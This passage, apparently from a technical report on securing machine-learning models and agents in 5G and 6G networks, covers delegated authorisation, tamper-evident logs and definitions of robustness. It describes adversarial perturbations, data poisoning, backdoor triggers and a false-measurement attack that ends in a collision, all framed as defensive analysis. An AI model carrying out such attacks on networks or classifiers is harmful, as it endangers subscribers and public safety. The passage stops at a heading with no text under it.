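The usual remedy is delegated permission, in which the agent acts with a credential that identifies both the agent and the person it represents, and that allows only certain actions for a limited time. Sarikaya and Schott suggest OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation protocol, for outside applications that want information from the mobile core. OAuth gives the application a token, so it never needs the owner's credentials. When one agent passes a task to another, the second agent's permissions should be no broader than the first's.

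5G already has a short delegation chain. When one function fetches a model on behalf of another, the request includes credentials from both, and the repository function checks both before it issues a token. Authorisation is harder with agents because their chains can be longer and nobody can list in advance every action a plan will need.

*Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the 6G work. It is an individual Internet-Draft by engineers at ZTE and China Telecom, not a standard, and is a work in progress dated July 2026 that expires in January 2027. 3GPP began its 6G architecture study in the third quarter of 2025, and the draft describes competing proposals. These proposals assume that an agent on a phone has a permanent identifier, either set in advance or assigned by the network after an outside server has authenticated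 the agent. In July 2026, 3GPP was still discussing how such agents should register.

One proposal puts control points between the agents and the rest of the network. The control points would validate requests from phones and outside applications, authorise agents' calls to ordinary network functions, and audit agents' plans before turning them into standard commands. Another proposal puts the agents in a separate domain with its own entry point and a translator to the conventional network.

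The control points seem the more important idea, whichever layout 3GPP chooses. Ordinary software can refuse a forbidden command whatever prompt led to it, whereas telling the agent to behave well only gives the model another input. Gaba and colleagues also place access checks between an agent's planning and its use of tools. They acknowledge that direct evidence from 6G is limited and that they extrapolate from agents in other settings, so nobody yet knows how often these attacks would succeed in a real network.

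### Evidence that convinces an outsider

Non-repudiation requires evidence that would convince someone outside the dispute, such as an auditor or a court. According to 3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023), a draft change to the security standard, the repository function can protect a token with either a digital signature or a message authentication code. The repository function creates the code with a key it shares with the function receiving the token. The recipient can safely act on the token because only the repository function could have made it, other than the recipient itself. An auditor, however, can't tell which of the two made it. A digital signature shows that the repository function did, as long as nobody has stolen the signing key.

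The supplier of a model can sign a record that contains the version number, the release date, a hash of the model file (a short value that in practice identifies the file's exact contents) and a reference to the training data. The signature proves that the supplier released that version, but not that the operator used it. The operator therefore needs to sign a second record of which version it put into service, where and when.

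A decision log connects these records to what the network did. An entry for the steering model should contain:

- the time and the cells involved
- the hash of the model in use
- the input, or a hash of an input stored elsewhere
- the forecast and the resulting command
- the identity and permission under which the system issued the command.

If each entry also includes a hash of the one before, nobody can delete or alter an entry in the middle without detection. An operator could still recompute the whole chain, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. Neither measure stops the operator from recording something false.

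The steering model's log needs much less storage than the modulation classifier's. If 10,000 cells each produce one 2-kilobyte entry a minute, the steering log grows by about 29 gigabytes a day. A classifier that reads 1,024 sample pairs at 4 bytes per pair, a thousand times a second, would add about 354 gigabytes a day at each receiver. An operator might keep only some of those inputs and store hashes of the rest, but it could not rerun the model from a hash alone.

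### Investigating a wrong steering decision

Suppose the steering model forecasts at 18:00 that cell B will be 40 percent full at 18:05. The network lowers the handover threshold, and 300 phones move to cell B, which overloads. The operator blames the supplier, and the supplier suspects that the operator was running an old version.

The log shows version 7, the input and a forecast of 40 percent. An investigator runs the signed copy of version 7 on the stored input and gets 40 percent again, apart from small rounding differences. This is strong evidence of which model, input and output produced the decision. If the second run had given 90 percent, the investigator would suspect the log or the copy that was running at 18:00, whose parameters someone might have changed in memory. (An agent based on a language model may not give the same answer twice, so its log has to preserve the plan and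 every command.)

Suppose the input included signal measurements from 20 phones, and version 7 forecasts 90 percent without them. The investigator then knows that the measurements caused the bad forecast, but not whether anyone falsified them. Twenty phones behind a newly parked lorry could have accurately reported the same measurements, and the investigator could not use signatures on the reports to tell the two cases apart.

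The log may not prove to an outsider that the phones sent those reports, because in 5G a phone and its base station protect measurement reports with a key they both hold. A subscriber could therefore claim that the operator invented the report. To find out whether the measurements were false, the investigator needs independent evidence, such as the base station's own measurements. The operator has to save that evidence at the time, because nobody can measure the 18:00 radio conditions the next morning.

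## Safety, and conflicts between objectives

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or surroundings, whatever the cause. The definition is limited to unacceptable harm because nobody can remove every risk. Electropedia's *safety* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, describes safety work as balancing many factors to reduce avoidable risks to an acceptable degree.

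Definitions of safety differ on what counts as harm. NIST's glossary entry for *safety* includes damage to equipment, property and the environment. The *IEC61508 Guide*, which explains a standard for safety in electronic control systems, counts only injury and damage to health, including when they result indirectly from damage to property. A drone crash in an empty field is a safety failure under NIST's definition but not under the guide's, so a contract should specify which definition it uses.

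Many languages have a single word for safety and security, as Electropedia notes. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) says that even in English the terms change meaning between industries, and argues that clearing up the ambiguity early helps engineers cover risks more completely.

### Harm with and without an attacker

If a base station's power supply fails at random and an emergency call takes four minutes to connect, a patient may die even though nobody attacked the system. By contrast, a rival who steals a modulation classifier's parameters breaches security but injures nobody.

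A failure without an attacker occurred in September 2025 at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications provider, when mistakes during a firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls for almost 14 hours. *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) reports that 605 people tried to call, about three quarters of the calls failed, and two of the failures resulted in deaths.

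Safety is a security objective because an attacker can deliberately cause the same harm as an accident. According to Menon and Vidalis, safety engineers usually deal with accidental failures and security engineers with malicious attacks. That division would exclude safety from the security objectives. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević argue that engineers now have to address accidental and malicious causes together.

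The case for treating safety as a security objective is strongest where a network helps to control physical equipment. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews vehicles, drones and robots that rely partly on remote computers. It lists failures that can affect their physical behaviour, including cloud outages, delayed calculations, unsafe model updates and compromised credentials. An outage puts a vehicle in the same danger whether an accident or an attack caused it.

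Ordinary safety calculations that assume independent failures also do not hold against an attacker. If two components fail independently, each in one hour out of a thousand, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. An attacker who can disable both will disable them in the same hour, at a time the attacker chooses.

### From a false measurement to a collision

Suppose a remote driver controls a delivery vehicle over the mobile network, and the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A misled steering model could lead to a collision as follows.

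| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner of 20 phones sends false measurements | Independent check: the base station's own measurements disagree |
| 2 | The model forecasts that cell B will be 40 percent full, when the true figure will be 95 | Independent check: a simple forecast from recent load disagrees |
| 3 | The network moves hundreds of phones, and the vehicle, to cell B | Limit: a cap on how much load can move each minute |
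| 4 | Cell B overloads, and messages arrive a second late in each direction | Conventional fallback: an algorithm with fixed rules takes over and balances measured load |
| 5 | The driver sees a pedestrian a second late, and the brake command takes another second | Local fallback: the vehicle brakes by itself when commands are out of date |
| 6 | The vehicle has travelled an extra 20 metres and hits the pedestrian | Nothing |

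The cap at step 3 works even if nobody notices the attack. If steering can add at most 5 percentage points of load a minute and other traffic stays level, a cell that is 80 percent full takes at least four minutes to fill. By then the measured load should have shown that the forecast was wrong.

The local fallback is the most important barrier because it also covers causes unrelated to the model. Ali and colleagues conclude that fast, safety-critical control usually has to stay on or close to the equipment, while remote computers are better suited to long-range planning and learning. If the vehicle brakes whenever its latest command is more than 0.2 seconds old, it travels about 2 metres before it starts to brake. The commands need timestamps, because a steady stream of messages that are all one second late would pass a check that only detects whether messages are still arriving.

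A check or fallback helps only if it doesn't share the model's weakness. For example, a conventional load-balancing algorithm could make the same mistake as the model if it uses the same false reports from the 20 phones.

A conventional algorithm can also be easier to attack than a learned one. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, compared learned links of the DeepJSCC type with classical ones. In simulation, an attacker with full knowledge of each system needed up to 14 to 16 times as much power (about 12 dB) to cause the same distortion in the learned links. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training on noisy channels, which makes the decoder respond smoothly to small changes. They had to design a new attack on the classical error-correcting code, and a better attack on the learned link might narrow the gap. Still,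 switching to a classical link during an attack could help the attacker, so an operator should test the fallback against the same attacker model.

### Rare errors that carry most of the cost

Suppose two steering models each handle a million connections a month, of which 1,000 are emergency calls. A wrong decision does 1 unit of harm on an ordinary connection, for example by stalling a video, and 10,000 units on an emergency call.

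| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95 percent | 99 percent |
| Errors on ordinary connections | 49,999 | 9,900 |
| Errors on emergency calls | 1 | 100 |
| Total cost | 59,999 | 1,009,900 |

Model B makes a fifth as many errors as Model A but does about 17 times as much harm. People will disagree about the weight of 10,000, but Model A is better as long as an error on an emergency call is more than about 405 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

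An attacker who caused 100 more errors on emergency calls would lower overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which no dashboard would show. Similarly, at Optus, emergency calls failed while ordinary calls still connected by another path. According to the Australian news agency AAP, Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 hours to understand the problem. Staff attributed early alerts to the upgrade, and a call centre did not pass on warnings from five callers. An operator therefore needs to measure emergency calls separately.

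Testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate. The tolerance in the steering model's table was fewer than one failed emergency call in a million. To be 95 percent confident of meeting it, a tester needs about three million calls without a failure. That result holds only for calls like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones, so limits and fallbacks have to provide most of the protection.

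### Turning off a suspect model

When a monitor suspects that someone is misleading the steering model, turning the model off seems to be the safe choice. This reduces availability, since the conventional algorithm presumably handles less traffic. Suppose an hour on the conventional algorithm does 1 unit of harm through congestion and an hour under attack does 500. Turning the model off then reduces expected harm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 500. An operator that followed this rule would accept many false alarms, and an attacker could trigger them to keep the model out of service.

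Other barriers make the conflict less severe. Menon and Vidalis base their approach to conflicts between safety and security on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. If the cap on load transfers reduces the harm done by an hour under attack from 500 units to 20, the operator can wait until the probability of an attack reaches 5 percent.

Shutting down a component can itself be dangerous. At Optus, the upgrade procedure shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. The operator should therefore confirm that the conventional algorithm is running and works before the model stops. The safe state also depends on the equipment. A delivery vehicle can usually brake to a halt, but a drone has to hold its position or land.

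### Logs that record where people were

The decision log that helped explain the wrong steering decision contains signal measurements from subscribers' phones. Kept for a year, it is also a rough record of where those subscribers went. Suomalainen and colleagues identify the underlying dilemma that data can mislead a model if nobody scrutinises it, but scrutinising it creates privacy problems.

One compromise is to keep only a hash of each input in the permanent log and to store the input elsewhere for, say, 30 days. Deleting the input later does not break the chain of hashes. But a hash is easy to reverse if the input has few possible values. If a measurement can take only 128 values, anyone with the log can hash all 128 and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each input before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the input.

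Once the operator deletes the inputs after 30 days, an investigator can no longer rerun the model on them. The operator should base the retention period on how quickly disputes usually arise, and keep the inputs longer when it already knows that something went wrong.

### Robust training can expose training data

The best-documented conflict is between robustness and privacy. Training a model on deliberately perturbed examples (adversarial training) makes it more robust, but can also make it considerably easier to work out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference).

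Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether defending image classifiers against adversarial examples makes it easier to infer what was in their training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their attacker correctly guessed whether a photograph had been used in training 57.43 percent of the time against an ordinary model and 75.67 percent against an adversarially trained one, where chance is 50 percent. All six defences they tested increased this risk.

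Adversarial training teaches a model to give stable answers in a small region around each training example, which increases that example's influence on the model. This stability carries over poorly to new examples. The CIFAR-10 model classified 96 percent of perturbed training images correctly, but only 47 percent of perturbed new ones. An attacker can therefore perturb a record and check whether the model remains confident, which suggests that the record was in the training data.

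*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) argued that the attacks in such studies mostly identify typical records that are at little risk. It repeated the comparison with a stronger attack, LiRA, which uses many models, some trained with a given record and some without it. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results. PGD is the standard form of adversarial training, TRADES balances accuracy under attack against accuracy without one, and AWP also perturbs the model's parameters during training. The last column is the share of members that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of non-members as members.

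| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Members identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 0.0 | 8.20 |
| PGD | 82.2 | 38.8 | 23.78 |
| TRADES | 80.0 | 45.2 | 17.88 |
| AWP | 82.6 | 45.9 | 10.58 |
| TRADES with AWP | 80.5 | 48.8 | 12.43 |

The conflict between robustness and privacy still appeared under the stronger test, where every robust model leaked more than the ordinary one. But AWP was more robust than PGD and leaked less than half as much, so greater robustness doesn't have to mean a greater loss of privacy.

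*DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) later tried to reduce the leakage directly by adding a penalty that discourages a model from memorising unusual examples. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the share of members identified fell from 20.29 to 12.39 percent, while accuracy under attack fell only from 35.96 to 35.03 percent. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, where the share fell from 67.23 to 64.65 percent.

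Adding differential privacy to adversarial training reduced accuracy far more. In Luo and Li's CIFAR-10 test, clean accuracy fell from 81 percent to below 39, and accuracy under attack fell from 36 percent to 24. In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) found that one such combination was as private in membership tests as models with differential privacy alone, though it had no formal guarantee.

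Conversely, training with differential privacy tends to make models less robust. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that limiting each example's influence and adding noise slows learning and leaves the boundaries between classes less smooth.

Researchers still dispute the size of the leak. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated LiRA's power, and that standard measures against overfitting greatly weaken the attack without reducing the model's accuracy. These measures may not help robust models much, since the robust models in the table still did far better on their training data than on new images.

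Defending training images against reconstruction can make a model less robust. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found that three privacy defences for face recognition worked by making models rely on patterns that people can't see and that small perturbations easily disrupt. Each percentage-point drop in reconstruction went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy under adversarial perturbation, depending on the perturbation's size.

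Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that some other defences seemed to avoid this trade-off in large part because testing was weak. When they adapted the attack to one leading defence, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised rose from 10.5 to 69.2 percent. With adapted attacks, leakage followed robustness much more closely across 13 defences and training methods. The researchers leave open whether a practical defence can prevent reconstruction without losing robustness.

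All of these experiments used images, so the numbers should not go into a radio specification. The conflict probably matters little for a modulation classifier trained on synthetic signals, but it matters more for a model that recognises individual phones or one trained on subscribers' measurements.

### Ranking objectives and setting limits

A specification can deal with conflicts by ranking the objectives. If safety ranks above availability, an engineer responding to an incident knows which to protect first. But under a strict ranking, the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of service. This could require leaving a steering model switched off, if that is the safest option.

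The alternative is to set a limit for each objective and choose the cheapest design that meets them all. Suppose a buyer of one of the CIFAR-10 models required clean accuracy of at least 82 percent, accuracy under attack of at least 45 percent, and no more than 12 percent of members identified. Only AWP would qualify. If the buyer raised the clean accuracy requirement to 90 percent, no model would qualify, and the buyer would learn before signing a contract that the requirements were incompatible. AWP's leakage also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.48 percentage points, so the buyer should test the specific model being sold rather than rely on the method's average.

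The tests have to check one model against all the limits. Otherwise, a supplier could demonstrate robustness with one version and privacy with another. Cresswell argues that improving one or two properties in isolation is not enough, because doing so often damages another.

Limits and rankings work best together. The operator follows the limits in normal operation and uses the ranking to choose which limit to break when it can't meet them all. For example, the specification might allow the steering model to be off for up to five hours a month, but require the operator to keep it off longer if turning it back on would put emergency calls at risk.

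## Robustness as accuracy that survives an attack

A requirement such as "at least 45 percent accuracy under attack" is only as clear as its definition of an attack. Suppose a model f receives an input x whose correct label is y, and an attacker can add any perturbation δ up to a budget e. Three quantities make the requirement exact:

A(0) = P(f(x) = y)

A(e) = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ within budget e)

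D(e) = A(0) − A(e).

A(0) is the clean accuracy, A(e) is the accuracy under attack, and D(e) is the drop from A(0) to A(e). An input counts towards A(e) only if no allowed perturbation makes the model's output wrong. If the model is right on 999 perturbations of a signal and wrong on the thousandth, the signal counts as a failure, because a capable attacker would send the thousandth.

The statement "accuracy must not drop sharply" then becomes

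D(e) ≤ t and A(e) ≥ m for every e from 0 to B,

where t is the largest acceptable drop, m is the lowest acceptable accuracy (the floor), and B is the largest budget the operator wants to withstand.

An attacker with a larger budget can always send a weaker perturbation, so A(e) never rises as e grows, and in theory an engineer needs to check only e = B. In practice, a test that tries only full-power perturbations can miss the worst one. Kim and colleagues note that the attacker's best choice does not necessarily use all the available power, because a neural network's class boundaries are complicated.

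The drop also has a geometric meaning. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error rate under attack into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to a class boundary for an allowed perturbation to push them across. In the notation above, natural error is 1 − A(0) and boundary error is D(e).

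### Why the requirement needs a floor

A modulation classifier that outputs "QPSK" for every input is right about 9 percent of the time if 11 modulations are equally common. No perturbation can change its output, so the drop in accuracy, D(e), is zero for every budget e. The classifier therefore meets any limit on the drop, but it fails a requirement that accuracy under attack be at least 80 percent.

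This classifier is also perfectly stable under an international standard for testing neural networks, which defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change (ISO/IEC, 2023). A supplier who promised only stability could therefore keep that promise with a model that ignores its input.

The minimum accuracy required under attack must be well above what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer, which depends on how common each class is. If 60 percent of the signals in a band are QPSK, a classifier that always answers "QPSK" is 60 percent accurate, with or without an attack.

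Two more realistic models show how the limits work together.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Model R | 88 | 82 | 6 |

If accuracy under attack must be at least 80 percent and no more than 10 points below accuracy without an attack, only Model R passes. But if an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy in percent is 95 − 35q for Model P and 88 − 6q for Model R, so Model P is more accurate overall until q reaches 7/29, or about 24 percent. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, Model R is the better choice once the attacker perturbs about 0.3 percent of inputs.

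A monthly average is a weak argument for Model P because an attacker chooses when to strike. An operator who most needs the spectrum monitor during a ten-minute emergency has to plan for 60 percent accuracy in those ten minutes.

The limit on the drop can reject the better of two models. Under the same two limits, a model that falls from 99 to 80 percent fails while one that falls from 90 to 80 percent passes, although the first is more accurate without an attack and equally accurate during one. A limit on the drop makes sense where engineers have built other parts of the network around the model's usual accuracy, so that a sudden change is itself harmful. Otherwise, an operator could keep the floor for accuracy under attack and replace the limit on the drop with a separate floor for clean accuracy.

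### Which label counts as correct

The definition of A(e) compares the output with y, the correct label of the original input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature and showed that they can give significantly different results.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if the new output differs from |
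|---|---|
| Prediction change | the model's output before the attack |
| Corrupted instance | the correct label of the original input |
| Error region | the correct label of the altered input |

A(e) follows the corrupted-instance definition, which suits the modulation classifier because a signal the legitimate transmitter sent as QPSK should still be classified as QPSK after an attacker adds a second waveform. The prediction-change definition is a poor choice for a contract because a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after an attack counts as having withstood it.

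The choice of definition can change which of two classifiers counts as more robust. In an example from Zhang, Xing and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line, and the correct label switches between positive and negative at intervals of length e. A perfect classifier labels every point correctly, but nearly every point is within e of one with the opposite label. Under the corrupted-instance definition, its accuracy under attack is therefore zero, while a classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50 percent. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier is never wrong, and the one that always answers "positive" scores zero.

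Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the general default. According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), however, engineers usually can't measure robustness this way because they have no correct labels for altered inputs.

Either definition can apply to the traffic-steering model, depending on the attack. If 20 phones send false measurements, the true load stays the same and the forecast should still match it. If the same phones start large downloads, the attacker has changed the load itself, and the forecast should match the new, higher load. An operator can measure the error-region version here by waiting five minutes and comparing the forecast with the actual load.

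### The curve of accuracy against budget

The least perturbation of a correctly classified input is the smallest one that makes the model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines A(e), the accuracy at perturbation budget e, as the share of inputs whose least perturbation is larger than e. A single list of least perturbations therefore gives the accuracy at every budget.

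Suppose a tester has ten signals and the classifier gets one wrong without an attack, so clean accuracy is 90 percent. The smallest perturbations that make it misclassify the other nine are −28, −24, −22, −19, −17, −14, −12, −9 and −6 dB relative to the signal. An attacker with a budget of −20 dB can cause errors on three of those nine, which lowers accuracy to 60 percent. A budget of −10 dB is enough to cause errors on seven of the nine, which lowers accuracy to 20 percent.

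Real attacks may not find the smallest perturbation that works. A weak attack that needs −15 dB where −22 dB would have been enough makes the model look more robust than it is, so a measured curve is never below the true one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to raise the perturbation power until accuracy reaches zero, since an attacker with no power limit could turn the input into an example of another class. If measured accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is probably too weak. The exception is a classifier that ignores its input, because its true accuracy stays at 9 percent at any perturbation power.

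A test at a single budget can also mislead a buyer, because the model that is best at −20 dB may not be best at −10 dB. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the budget moved 17 defences for small photographs by at least five places in a ranking. A buyer who isn't sure of the attacker's power should ask for the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

"Sharply" can refer to the size of the fall on such a curve, which the limit on D(e) controls; to the slope, such as the percentage points lost per decibel; or to a threshold, where accuracy holds until the budget reaches some level and then collapses.

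Suppose the accuracy of two classifiers falls from 90 to 30 percent as the attacker's budget rises from −30 to −10 dB. The first loses 3 points per decibel. The second loses nothing up to −21 dB and all 60 points by −20 dB. At a budget of −22 dB, the first is 66 percent accurate and the second 90 percent. If the operator has underestimated the budget by 2 dB, the first loses 6 more points and the second loses 60. This mistake is easy to make in radio, where an attacker in open space gains about 6 dB by halving the distance to the receiver.

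*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) separates the two shapes with a numerical rule, which it applies to software that an attacker tries to fool by writing part of the text it reads. A curve counts as a cliff if the part of the change from 10 to 90 percent takes up at most a quarter of the tested range. That part takes up 16 of the 20 dB for the gradual classifier and less than 1 dB for the other. If the whole change falls between two widely spaced budgets, the rule leaves the shape unresolved, so testers need small steps near a suspected cliff. A specification should also state whether the budget axis is in decibels or plain power ratios, because the same curve has different slopes on the two scales.

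### Power limits at a radio receiver

For a radio classifier, the model's input is the received signal described earlier, and the budget limits ‖δ‖², the power of the perturbation as sent:

r = h₁x + h₂δ + n, with ‖δ‖² ≤ P_max.

A(e) is then the probability that f(r) is the modulation of x for every δ that meets the limit.

As plain ratios at the receiver, the PSR and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) are

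PSR = |h₂|²P_δ / (|h₁|²P_x)

PNR = |h₂|²P_δ / P_n,

where P_δ and P_x are the transmitted powers and P_n is the noise power. Suppose the legitimate transmitter uses 10 watts and the attacker 0.1 watts, which is 20 dB less. If the attacker is closer and loses 15 dB less on the way, the PSR at the receiver is −5 dB. If the signal arrives 10 dB above the noise, the PNR is 5 dB, so the perturbation is about three times as strong as the noise. That is too strong to count as nearly imperceptible for Sadeghi and Larsson, who set the limit at a PNR of 0 dB.

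An operator can state the attack budget as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which limits how much the attacker distorts the signal, or as a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which limits how noticeable the perturbation is.

The definition of A(e) also assumes that the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each signal. Many real attackers can't, because they don't know what the transmitter is about to send. They have to choose one waveform for all signals, called a universal perturbation. Accuracy against them is

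A_univ(e) = the minimum, over every δ within budget e, of P(f(x + δ) = y).

A_univ(e) is never lower than A(e) and can be much higher. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes without an attack, one waveform makes it misclassify half of all signals, and a different waveform makes it misclassify the other half. An attacker who can choose between them for each signal reduces accuracy to zero. If no other waveform causes more errors, an attacker who must use the same waveform for every signal can only reduce accuracy to 50 percent.

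An attacker who has to transmit before knowing the noise cannot tailor a perturbation as precisely as one who sees the final input. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), simulated channel noise added after the perturbation eliminated the effect of two attacks, including one that used a universal perturbation. A third attack, PGD, still worked under heavy noise. A supplier's figure for "accuracy under attack" could come from any of these settings, so the requirement has to specify what the attacker knows and when.

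### Poisoned training data and numerical forecasts

For a poisoning attack, the budget b is the share of the training data, or of the phones that send model updates, under the attacker's control. Accuracy under attack becomes the accuracy, on untouched inputs, of the worst model that the attacker can cause the training procedure to produce:

A_train(b) = the minimum, over every change to at most a share b of the training data, of P(f_changed(x) = y).

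The baseline is harder to measure for a poisoning attack than for an evasion attack. In an evasion attack, a tester can usually remove the perturbation and measure clean accuracy. But if someone has already poisoned the training data, the operator has no clean model to compare with, and D(b) is unknown. The operator can still check the floor, provided the test data is clean. To measure the drop, a tester can start with a small, carefully checked data set and poison it deliberately.

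A backdoor attack has two budgets, one for poisoning the training data and one for adding the trigger to the input. Suppose a poisoned classifier is right 95 percent of the time on ordinary signals and 3 percent of the time on signals with the trigger. Measuring only A_train(b), which uses ordinary signals, would show no drop in accuracy. The operator needs to measure A(b, e), the accuracy when the attacker can both poison a share b of the training data and perturb the input by up to e.

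For regression, the definition needs a tolerance τ for the error:

A(e) = P(|f(x + δ) − y| ≤ τ for every δ within budget e).

The robustness row in the steering model's table fits this form, with τ set to 5 percentage points of load and a floor of 90 percent. The attacker's budget is a number of phones, because transmit power is irrelevant to false measurements.

Some defences try to detect altered inputs instead of predicting correctly despite them. Legashev (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, reports that regression models tested on 5G network data were vulnerable, and that a separate classifier identified altered data with 98 percent accuracy. A contract has to specify how to count an input that the detector rejects. If every rejection counts as a success, a detector that rejects everything scores 100 percent under attack.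 Counting rejected clean inputs as errors in A(0) exposes this problem, because that detector's A(0) is then zero.

### The least power that causes a given amount of harm

A tolerance treats an error of 6 points and an error of 60 points as equally wrong. For models that reconstruct a picture or estimate a channel, engineers usually care about the size of the error, or distortion. Zhang and colleagues, in their comparison of learned and classical links, therefore fixed the distortion and measured the power needed to cause it:

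ρ* = the smallest attack power for which distortion is at least L*,

where L* is the distortion that the operator wants to prevent. A larger ρ* means a more robust system.

They also derived a lower bound on this power for a learned decoder. The bound depends on G, the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a change in its input. If distortion is squared error and L₀ is the distortion without an attack, the argument is short. A perturbation of power ρ has length √ρ, so it moves the output by at most G√ρ. The output was already √L₀ away from the truth, so the new distance is at most √L₀ + G√ρ. To reach a distance of √L*, the attacker needs

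ρ ≥ (√L* − √L₀)² / G².

If L₀ is 1, L* is 9 and G is 2, the attacker needs a power of at least 1. If training makes the decoder smoother and reduces G to 1, the attacker needs a power of at least 4, which is 6 dB more. The bound gives no assurance when G is large, and the true ρ* may be far above it.

Accuracy under attack and least power can both be read from the same kind of curve, which plots harm against the attack's power. An engineer can fix the power and read off the harm to get accuracy under attack, or choose a level of harm and find the least power that causes it. The ISO/IEC standard on neural networks similarly allows closed questions, such as whether the output varies by less than a threshold, and open ones, such as how large a region of inputs is stable.

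Least power is convenient for comparing designs because nobody has to guess how much power the attacker has. But an operator still needs that guess to decide whether a design is good enough. For example, a ρ* of 2 watts might be enough against a battery-powered device but not against a vehicle with a generator.

### Noise, unfamiliar data, reliability and resilience

A noise test, which suppliers may offer as evidence of robustness, measures average accuracy over random disturbances, whereas A(e) depends on the worst disturbance for each signal. For example, a classifier that takes 128 pairs of samples receives 256 numbers, and random noise spreads its power evenly over 256 directions. If only one direction is harmful, noise needs on average 256 times as much power (24 dB more) as a designed perturbation to put the same power into that direction. Real classifiers have many harmful directions,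 so the difference in power is smaller.

Performance on unfamiliar data is separate from robustness because no attacker is involved. A classifier trained in open countryside may do badly in a city, where there are many echoes. This lowers A(0) and can make the drop under attack look smaller, because a model that scores 50 percent in the city before an attack has less accuracy to lose. Operators should therefore measure clean accuracy where they will use the model.

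ISO/IEC's quality model for AI treats robustness as part of reliability, which means working as intended for a stated time under stated conditions. arc42, a reference site on software quality, gives the model's definition of robustness as maintaining functional correctness "under any circumstances". No radio classifier could literally meet this definition, since a strong enough jammer defeats any receiver. The definition also doesn't specify an attacker or an attack budget, so it can't replace A(e) in a contract.

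A new standard, ISO/IEC (2026), describes resilience as the ability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity, while robustness covers only withstanding it. Suppose an attack starts at midnight and is meant to last all day, and two classifiers are each 95 percent accurate beforehand. The first is robust, and its accuracy drops to 90 percent for the full 24 hours. The second drops to 40 percent, but the operator finds and blocks the attacker after ten minutes, and its accuracy returns to 95 percent. The second averages 94.6 percent over the day and gives more correct answers, although during the attack it falls below any reasonable minimum accuracy. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on what could go wrong in ten minutes.

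EU law divides the terms differently again. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, while measures against adversarial examples and poisoning come under cybersecurity. A supplier's "robustness" documents for the EU might therefore omit tests against attackers, which an operator should look for under cybersecurity.

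### A narrow definition and a broad one

Even researchers concerned with attacks define robustness in two ways. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G* (Sanon, Sant and Schotten, 2025) defines it as a model's ability to keep making accurate predictions on adversarial inputs. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a system's resilience to attacks on its integrity, availability and confidentiality.

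If a customer copies the steering model by submitting queries, the forecasts remain as accurate as before, so the system is still robust in the narrow sense. It is no longer robust in the broad sense, because the model was confidential. A latency attack that delays correct answers also violates only the broad definition.

The broad definition makes some practical sense, because a thief can use the copy to design better perturbations. But it turns robustness into a summary of other objectives, and no single number could show whether a system meets it. An operator would still need separate limits for theft, delay and wrong answers. The narrow definition, which A(e) expresses, is therefore more useful in a specification. A supplier who advertises a "robust" system should say which definition they are using.

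### What an accuracy figure can hide

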